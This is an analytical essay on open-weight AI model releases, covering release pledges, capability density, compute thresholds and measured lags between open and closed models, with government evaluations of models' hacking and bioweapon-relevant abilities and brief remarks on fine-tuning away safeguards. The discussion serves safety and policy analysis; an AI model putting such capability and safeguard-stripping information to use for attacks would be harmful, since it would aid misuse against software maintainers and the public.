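A developer gets goodwill as soon as it promises to open a model, but any harm to its business comes later, when the release is due and the old model may still compete with its paid products. The people waiting for the weights have usually paid nothing and signed no contract, so they can do little except complain. A promise is more credible if outsiders can tell exactly when the company has broken it.

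A company can be held to a promise only if it names a version and a date. Musk's promise about Grok 3 named the version but gave only an approximate date, and according to press accounts, so did Meta's promise about Muse Spark 1.2. Meta could argue that nine and a half weeks is "a few". A general commitment to open older models is weaker still, because the company can always point to a different model or a later year.

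The promise also has to specify what the company will publish. "We will open Grok" turned out to mean a base model in 2024 and a finished model under a restrictive licence in 2025. Both releases fit that wording, but they were useful to different people. A company could even keep such a promise by releasing a version it had deliberately made much worse.

A firm release date creates a safety problem, however. In the year after launch, testers may discover that a model is much better at hacking than anyone had realised. The company would then have to choose between breaking its promise and publishing weights that it cannot take back. A responsible pledge therefore needs to let the company withhold the weights in such a case.

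The way out has to be narrow. If a company promises to publish "when it is safe", it can delay for commercial reasons and call them safety reasons, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference. It could instead specify in advance which test result would stop the release. The maker of the invented Heron models might promise:

*We will publish the finished weights of Heron 2 under Apache 2.0 by 30 September 2027, unless our tests place it above the cyberattack threshold in our safety framework. In that case we will publish the test results by the same date.*

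Under this pledge, the company would be in clear breach if it said nothing on 1 October. It could still withhold the model, but it would have to show evidence of a specific danger. In August 2026, Meta already had most of what such a pledge requires, including a named model and a safety framework with thresholds for release, and it could have added a date.

Heron's maker would still run the tests itself and could design them to produce the result it wanted. That would be harder if an outside evaluator decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. The company could also write the release date into its contracts with customers, who could claim compensation if it missed the date without a qualifying test result.

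## Why a small model is not a safe one

Google and OpenAI have kept their open models less capable than their flagships mainly by making them small. This makes a release safer only if models with fewer parameters are less dangerous. That is a poor assumption when comparing models from different years, because developers keep getting more ability out of each parameter.

### Capability density

Capability density is how much measured ability a model delivers per parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, proposed a way to measure it by comparing each model with a family of reference models that differ mainly in size. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its effective size is 12 billion and its density is 3:

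density = effective size ÷ actual size

Nobody has trained a reference model at every size, so the team had to estimate effective size. They trained six small models, from 5 million to about 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve showing how errors in predicting correct answers shrink as parameters and training data grow. Because models this small mostly guess on real tests, the team used larger, fully trained models to fit a second curve linking prediction error to test score. They then worked backwards through both curves to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to reach a given score, assuming it had trained on a trillion tokens of text.

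The team measured the density of 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, which means it needed more than ten times as many parameters as a reference model with the same score. By 2024 the best small models had reached a density of about 3. The highest density on record doubled roughly every 3.3 months, a trend the team called the densing law. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University.

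At that rate, the size needed to match a fixed 100-billion-parameter model after t months is 100 billion × 2^(−t/3.5).

| Time since the original model | Parameters needed to match it |
|---|---|
| At release | 100 billion |
| 1 year | 9.3 billion |
| 2 years | 860 million |
| 3 years | 80 million |
| 4 years | 7 million |

After one year the matching model would fit on a laptop, and after two on a phone. The formula must stop holding before three years, because by then the matching model would be smaller than the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019, which could barely stay on topic for a page.

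The team's measure of effective size is one weak point. Near the top of a test, scores rise slowly with model size, so one or two extra points can translate into a huge increase in effective size. Some developers also train on material resembling the tests, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge inflates scores. The trend line follows only the models that set density records, and a typical small model is less dense. The team also had an interest in the result. It included staff of ModelBest, which helps build the MiniCPM series of small models, one of which was among the densest measured.

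Prices suggest a somewhat slower rate than the densing law, which implies that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance falls elevenfold each year. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, even though better chips and competition between companies also lower prices. The comparison is rough, since a model that writes longer answers costs more to run at any size.

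However, the case against relying on size as a safeguard holds even if density grows more slowly. If density doubled only every six months, a model with about 6 billion parameters could match the 100-billion-parameter model after two years.

### From the frontier to a gaming computer

In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best available performance takes 6 to 12 months to reach hardware that people can buy for their homes. The estimate is for a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which Epoch AI priced at under $2,500.

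Epoch calculated that, with weights compressed to about four bits each, the older RTX 4090 could hold a model of up to 28 billion parameters and the RTX 5090 one of up to 40 billion. It then fitted one line through the scores of the best open models under those limits and another through the scores of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the two lines. The small models were 7.4 months behind on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, 7.3 months behind on MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of subjects, and 6.3 months behind on an index combining several tests. In Arena's public votes they were 12.4 months behind. That longer delay is consistent with Epoch's warning that developers may tune small models for particular tests, so the delay in ordinary use may be longer than the other three figures.

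Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, included no newer version of this estimate in October 2026, but recent scores allow a rough check. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, from April 2026, scores 85.7 on GPQA Diamond. The first model in Epoch's data to pass that score was Grok 4, in July 2025, about nine months earlier. This comparison uses a single model and a test that is nearly too easy for the best systems, but it gives no sign that the delay has grown.

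Progress can be uneven across subjects. In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 31 on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25. About two years later, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61 with less than a four-hundredth of the 1.8 trillion parameters that Epoch lists for GPT-4. But it scored only 52 on MMLU-Pro, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 2 from 2023.

### How small models improved

Developers now train small models on far more text. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and it cleaned the Llama 3 data more carefully. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data.

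In 2022, DeepMind researchers calculated that a developer with a fixed training budget gets the best model by training it on about 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI found that recent open models use about 20 times that ratio. Training a small model for so long is an inefficient way to reach a given score, but the developer pays for training only once, and a smaller model costs less to run each time someone uses it. With enough use, the smaller model is cheaper overall.

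Distillation has also helped. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on outputs from R1, its much larger reasoning model. The distilled model scored 62 on GPQA Diamond, while Alibaba's own version of the same size scored 47. Distillation doesn't always work this well. When Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed and distilled models with their originals, only one, Gemma 2 9B, had a higher density than its original. They suspect developers had not trained the others for long enough.

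The DeepSeek student improved partly because it had learned from R1 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. With this extra computation on each question, a small model can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered at once. The densing law does not include this gain, because the team tested models that had not yet been trained to reason at length.

### Muse Glimmer

In August 2026, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. It shows how much of a flagship's ability a developer can pass on to a small open model.

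Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* says that Meta first trained Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs, a method called distillation, then on longer texts and examples of agent work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task in many steps. Meta finished with more distillation and with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, reports that a compressed copy of the model takes up 17 gigabytes, fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card and loses about 1 percent of its accuracy. With a small helper model, an RTX 5090 graphics card can generate 233 tokens a second, or a million in about 70 minutes.

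The table compares Glimmer with the April version of Muse Spark. The first two Muse Spark scores come from *Life After Llama*, an article on Meta's change of strategy, and the others come from Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. Test settings may differ slightly between the two models.

| Test | Subject | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSearchQA | Research on the web | 74.8 | 74.6 |
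| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 39.9 | 22.0 |
| WMDP-Bio | Biology relevant to weapons, multiple choice | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| WMDP-Chem | Chemistry relevant to weapons, multiple choice | 85.6 | 75.2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | 87.3 | 80.2 |
| VCT | Practical problems in virology | 49.7 | 37.0 |

Glimmer matches its teacher at searching the web and nearly matches it on multiple-choice biology. It is much weaker on the academic exam and in practical virology.

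Those gaps matter because Meta had judged Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology without safeguards. It rated Glimmer "moderate or lower". Besides the knowledge tests in the table, Meta ran tests on the specific obstacles that tend to stop real attackers. In Meta's judgment, Glimmer inherited much of its teacher's scientific ability but is not as dangerous.

The size of the margin is unclear. When Jasper Götting and colleagues introduced the VCT in 2025, expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions from their own specialities, well below Glimmer's 37. The same model card gives the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model a score of 43.5, about six points below Muse Spark. Models that run on a gaming graphics card now do well on one of the tests developers use to check whether a model could help someone complete a weapon, though a high score doesn't show that it can.

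Meta did not test Glimmer as directly for hacking. It had already rated Muse Spark "moderate or lower" there, and it inferred the same rating for Glimmer because Glimmer is broadly weaker. Meta was relying on the second premise of the safety argument, that less capable models are less dangerous. The inference works only if Glimmer is weaker at hacking in particular. Meta designed Glimmer for programming and tool use, which hacking also requires, and Glimmer matches its teacher on web research. A direct test would have been better evidence. Meta's safety framework didn't require a risk assessment, because Glimmer's lower general ability placed it outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI", but Meta says it did one as a precaution.

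Small size can also make misuse easier. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) estimates that one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough to fine-tune Glimmer by training a small add-on to its weights. Retraining all the weights takes eight such processors. Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, needs far more hardware just to run. More people can therefore get the hardware to strip a small model's safeguards, and they can do it without renting a large cluster from a company that might notice.

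### What small models still lack

Small models can't store as many facts as large ones. A model can work out the answer to an unfamiliar equation, but it must have stored a fact such as a particular museum's founding year. Earlier research suggests that language models hold 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 30 billion parameters could hold at most 15 gigabytes of facts, while Muse Spark Open could hold about 400.

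*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. It used 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, with some of the hardest asking about the work of rarely cited researchers. Bigger models did much better, but across 100 open models with known release dates, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If the densing law applied to facts, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by about 0.1 points, too small a change to distinguish from zero. Li presents this as a refutation of the law, but it is better seen as a limit on what the law covers, since the law's original five tests mostly measure reasoning, programming and knowledge of well-known facts.

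Some of this weakness disappears when a model can search. Glimmer scored 18 points below Muse Spark on Humanity's Last Exam, which it took without tools, but the two were level on DeepSearchQA, where they could look things up. A person planning an attack can likewise give the model papers and manuals to read. Practical knowledge is harder to supply when few people have written it down or the user doesn't know to look for it. Glimmer's results fit this pattern. It scored 2 points below its teacher on multiple-choice biology and 13 points below on practical virology. Having fewer parameters probably reduces the help a model can give with biological weapons, but a multiple-choice test will not show most of the difference.

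Small models are also worse at long tasks. On the command-line jobs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, Glimmer scored 51.7 and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4. One reason is that small differences in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the job 61 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it finishes 8 percent of the time.

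An attacker can sometimes make up for a small model's low success rate by trying again. If each attempt is independent and has an 8 percent chance of success, 30 attempts give a 92 percent chance that at least one works. Repetition suits tasks where a failure barely sets the attacker back and success is easy to recognise, such as searching for a flaw in a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer. It works badly against a live network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders, and in a laboratory, where a failed attempt can waste weeks of work and scarce materials.

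Some harmful work needs neither rare facts nor long plans. A scam message is short, and a criminal can send thousands and profit from a few replies. A small model that writes fluently is good enough for this, and a larger model would help less here than it would with a complicated intrusion. The danger of a small model depends on the type of misuse, which a limit on parameters doesn't take into account.

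### Rules that count computation

Regulators rarely use parameter counts alone. They more often use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which is commonly estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A developer can calculate this before training starts, and among models from the same period, those trained with more compute are usually more capable.

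The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Open-source models below the threshold qualify for the Act's exemption, though their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

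A law that applies only to models above a fixed threshold of training compute covers less over time, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. Epoch AI estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold each year. An ability that first took 10^25 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 2.8 × 10^23 after two years. The law would then apply to the first model with a dangerous ability but not to the smaller models that later match it.

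A fixed threshold on training compute is defensible if the purpose is to examine new abilities when they first appear, since nobody yet knows what the largest models can do. It gives much less protection against abilities already known to be dangerous. Lowering the threshold every year to keep up with better training methods would also bring in many older, much weaker models that used the same amount of compute with worse methods.

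Distillation widens the gap between compute and ability, as the invented Heron models illustrate. Suppose that Heron 2 uses all 900 billion of its parameters on every token and that its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes about 8 × 10^25 operations, eight times the threshold. Training the 30-billion-parameter Heron 2 Small on the same amount of text takes 2.7 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold.

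The Act's preamble says the count should include the computation used to generate synthetic data, so the company would have to add the computation Heron 2 used to write training examples. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter. A trillion tokens from Heron 2 would add 1.8 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 4.5 × 10^24, still less than half the threshold. The preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but it does not mention training the teacher model, which took most of the computation. Muse Glimmer is about the same size as Heron 2 Small, and by the standard formula Meta could have trained it on 56 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 operations.

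Counting the teacher's training would close this gap, but it would also put every student of a large model over the threshold, including a tiny one that only translates menus.

The Act lets the European Commission work around these problems by changing the threshold as methods improve, or by designating a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its results on capability tests. But the Commission needs test results to designate a distilled model this way, and the presumption gives the developer of a small model no reason to produce them.

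## How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers compare open and closed models by their test scores, because neither size nor training compute shows how capable a model is. Their estimates of the gap vary widely. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, they range from about two months behind the best closed models to about eight. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use different tests and measure the gap between different dates.

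### Lag and gap on one chart

The distance between open and closed models can be shown on a chart of test scores over time. One line shows the score of the best closed model available to the public on each date, and a lower line shows the same for open-weight models. Each line steps up when a better model is released. The capability gap is the vertical distance between the lines on a given day, in points. The lag is the horizontal distance between them at a given score, which is the time between a closed model first reaching that score and an open model first reaching it.

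Raschka charted open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days earlier. By 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro.

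Raschka's other figure for Kimi, 93 days, runs from 1 September to 3 December. It includes the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights, so it measures how out of date the best open model is now. The 64-day figure measures how long this level of ability was available only in closed models, which is the period that matters for preparation time.

The second kind of figure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Suppose a new best open model arrived every 100 days, always 64 days behind on arrival. The figure would climb from 64 to 164 days before each new release. Someone checking daily would report an average of 114 days, while someone checking the same models only on release days would report 64.

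Neither figure predicts when open models will match today's best closed model. Researchers can measure a lag only once an open model has caught up, and on 3 December no open model had reached 368.

### Whose models are being compared

Raschka's chart compares the open frontier, the best open-weight model from any developer, with the best closed model from any developer. A developer's own open model may be much further behind its flagship, so that gap can make open models in general look much weaker than they are. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and GPT-5, its flagship. They score 140.8 and 150.0 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, a gap of about nine points. Alibaba had already published a Qwen3 model that scores 145.8, so the open frontier was at most about four points behind GPT-5. The score for gpt-oss-120b is uncertain,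 with a range of 135 to 148.

Companies also have more capable models than the ones they have released to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Measuring from partner access would add 13 days to the lag behind that model. If a company never releases a model or its scores, outsiders can't measure the lag behind it. Published lags therefore tend to understate how far open models are behind the best models in existence, by an amount only the companies know.

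### General ability

Epoch AI first used its index to estimate the gap in October 2025, covering models released since January 2023. It measured how much later open models reached each score than closed ones, then averaged the results. The average lag was 3.5 months (90 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch's headline rounded down to three. The average gap in scores was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

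In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points, narrower than in its earlier estimate. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better.

The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random samples of the test results to allow for noise in the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. An open model could therefore count as level with a closed model that was probably better. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Six months fits better with the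 8-point gap, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

A change in method alone could account for the rise from three months to four, which Epoch AI presents as a slight widening of the gap. In October, Epoch measured the time until an open model caught up, while in May it measured the time until a better open model arrived.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI used nine tests in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has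 a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models, including scores from some older tests, and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5, then the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

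### Hacking

Britain's AISI measured the lag in hacking ability separately, using short tasks and long simulated attacks. Each of the 70 short tasks tests one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest suit technically minded beginners, and the hardest need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

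The main long test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI combined the two kinds of test to estimate a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

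Kimi K3 came out the following month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two strongest closed models. The network had no active defenders, so even a complete run doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

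The two institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked them to build working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. The gap is large, but the institutes did not convert it into a lag in months.

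By October the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had released in August. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

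The lag of six to seven months runs from April, when closed models passed GLM-5.3's score, to October. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag at release was about four months. Measured at release, Epoch AI's result is at the short end of AISI's range.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and found that both could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous, but Epoch AI's scores also put the two models fairly close together.

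The most recent test is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. AISI built new simulated networks with stronger security, and Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three of them as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months. On Raschka's general index, Kimi was only 64 days behind.

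### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek V4 Pro went through enough different tests to show how much the choice matters.

| Tests | Performance of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tests DeepSeek chose for its own report | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
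| CAISI's tests in five fields | Similar to GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The first and last rows differ mainly because they use different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, so it evidently ran the model correctly. But it also used tests whose questions are not public. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, they scored 74 and 81 percent.

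Epoch AI thinks open developers may tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do, which would make the lag look shorter on those tests than it is. A comparison of 17 tests, eight of them private, supports this. It measured how long open models took to match a given score after a closed model first reached it. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

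Some of that difference may come from hosting. Researchers who want to keep their test questions secret often avoid the developer's own servers and run open models through other companies, which sometimes set the models up badly. That would make open models look worse on private tests in particular. CAISI avoided this problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights on rented machines it controlled, and it still found a lag of eight months, so hosting can't explain the whole difference.

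Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's weights, so the two institutes tested it through hosting arrangements that limited which hacking tests they could run. Their overall hacking score for Kimi K3 came entirely from the 41 browser flaws. A later test using the weights could have produced a different estimate.

Results also depend on elicitation, the work testers do to get the best performance out of a model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a set of instructions that Zhipu recommends. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance in its July study, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them. An attacker with the weights and plenty of time could get better performance from them. In the joint tests of closed models, British and American testers switched off the outer safeguards,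 so the scores measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

Open models usually lag further behind closed ones on long tasks than on short ones, as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both did. When a model stalls halfway through a simulated attack, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of its plan. The difference matters because an attacker could do the planning and use the model only for the technical steps, in which case the short tasks would better indicate the danger.

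Most of these tests give each model the same number of tokens, although open models are often much cheaper to run. At the list prices AISI used, one full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. The lag would probably be shorter if the tests spent the same amount of money on each model, at least for tasks where repeated attempts help.

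### What distillation passes on

A model can also be much closer to the frontier in one field than in another. One possible cause is distillation from a closed model that refuses some requests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would include many examples of programming but few of hacking, and a model trained on them would also be weak at hacking.

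This may partly explain Kimi K3, but two other results suggest that the effect is neither general nor lasting. CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, whose overall ability matched that of a closed model from December 2025 while its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. Moonshot also overcame the weakness within about three months. Constantin reports that on the company's own test of attacks on real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of tasks and Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent. Moonshot reached the higher score despite having cut its hacking data.

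DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored even higher on Moonshot's test, at 85.7 percent. The best open model overall may therefore not be the best open model for hacking, and someone who tracks only the overall leader could underestimate how well the models attackers can download are able to hack.

### Are the frontiers converging?

The gap in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's rise from three months to four is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, even before allowing for the change of method. Raschka's figures for individual models also go up and down. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta published it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The two Kimi figures could be the start of a decline, but two models from the same company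 are too few to establish a trend. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind in December, though an open Kimi model had already scored higher by then.

Open models seem to lag further on tests closer to real use. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that they were about seven months behind at following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. When it gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. If developers tune open models to well-known tests, a short lag on a general index may be a poor guide to how useful the models are at work.

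AISI's estimate of how far open models lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by the middle of 2026, although the earlier range comes from internal tests that AISI has not described in detail. Since then the lag has stayed about the same, at roughly four months for GLM-5.3 and five for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

The capability gap has varied much more than the lag, because closed models improve unevenly. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. Three months later Kimi K3 was still far behind, but GLM-5.3 closed most of that distance in August. Someone comparing scores could therefore have concluded in July that the gap was widening and in August that it was narrowing. Over the whole year, open models stayed a few months behind and became much more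 capable. A steady lag only delays when open models reach each new level of ability, including the levels that make an attack easier.

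## What a delay buys defenders

If closed models learn to find a certain kind of software flaw in April, and the first open model with the same skill appears in August, software maintainers have four months to repair those flaws before anyone can use an open model to find them. This head start is the third premise of the safety argument and the best reason to delay releasing a model.

### The case for a head start

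*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this head start should keep recurring. Better chips and methods make it cheaper every year to train a model to a given standard. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Falling costs have an access effect, in which more people can afford any given ability, and a performance effect, in which the same money buys a better model. The companies that spend the most therefore stay ahead, while others reach the level those companies had earlier.

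If that is right, dangerous abilities should appear first at a few large developers and spread later. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between the critical period, which ends immediately if a developer publishes the weights. They suggest that those developers use their better models to build defences during this period.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, uses the same cost trend to argue against restricting dangerous models forever, because a government trying to keep a fixed ability out of everyone's hands would have to watch more people each year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she proposes treating the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Some of that preparation needs no AI, such as helping utilities rework their security or planning how to recover from a large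 attack. Toner supports keeping frontier models private for months or years to lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because defenders can start earlier.

AISI's preparation time is nearly the same interval, but it starts only when defenders can use the closed model. None of these arguments depends on open models being weak or on developers keeping a capability to themselves for long. A flaw that a maintainer fixes in May stays fixed however good the open models released in August are, and people who want the open model only have to wait.

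### When a delay is long enough

Let L be the preparation time, and let D be the time defenders need to finish protecting themselves. The delay gives full protection only if

L ≥ D

and only if defenders use it. A hospital with no access to the closed model, or no staff to act on what it finds, gains nothing from a long L.

One developer can't set L alone. If the maker of the invented Heron models waits a year to publish, but a rival publishes an equally capable model after four months, L is four months. In hacking, open models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to seven months. Toner adds that L could shrink without a new release if someone finds a way to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking.

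D varies from one defender to the next, so a delay shorter than the longest D can still help. If 70 percent of computers have been patched by the time the open model arrives, attackers have only 30 percent of the targets they would have had without the delay. Whether that is good enough depends on how much damage they can do with those targets.

### Software: finding and repairing flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders this kind of head start. After a month, the roughly 50 organisations with access to Claude Mythos Preview had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model.

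Other defenders with access also used the delay. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Fixing vulnerabilities has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and publishes running totals for that work (Anthropic, 2026).

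| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers can work on only a limited number at once, and some asked Anthropic to slow its reports. Anthropic's own reporting is limited by how fast people can check the flaws first.

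The security firm VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion from the same records in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them added in two months while Anthropic's list grew by nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why this count is lower than 629. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, even without replying to the report. Neither number includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repaired in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Cornelißen runs a small scanning service, so both have a stake in the comparison.

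Close to half of the 5,087 reports also appear to be less than two months old, and maintainers may still fix the problems they describe. The ledger, which lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, had only 2,736 entries on 8 September.

Even so, the volunteers had not finished when GLM-5.3, the open model with hacking ability close to Mythos Preview's, came out in August, about four months after Glasswing began. In early September the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed. If that count was as incomplete then as it was in November, maintainers had patched around 600 flaws out of more than 26,000 candidates. Many candidates are minor or mistaken, but a large number of real flaws were still unpatched when attackers could download a comparable model.

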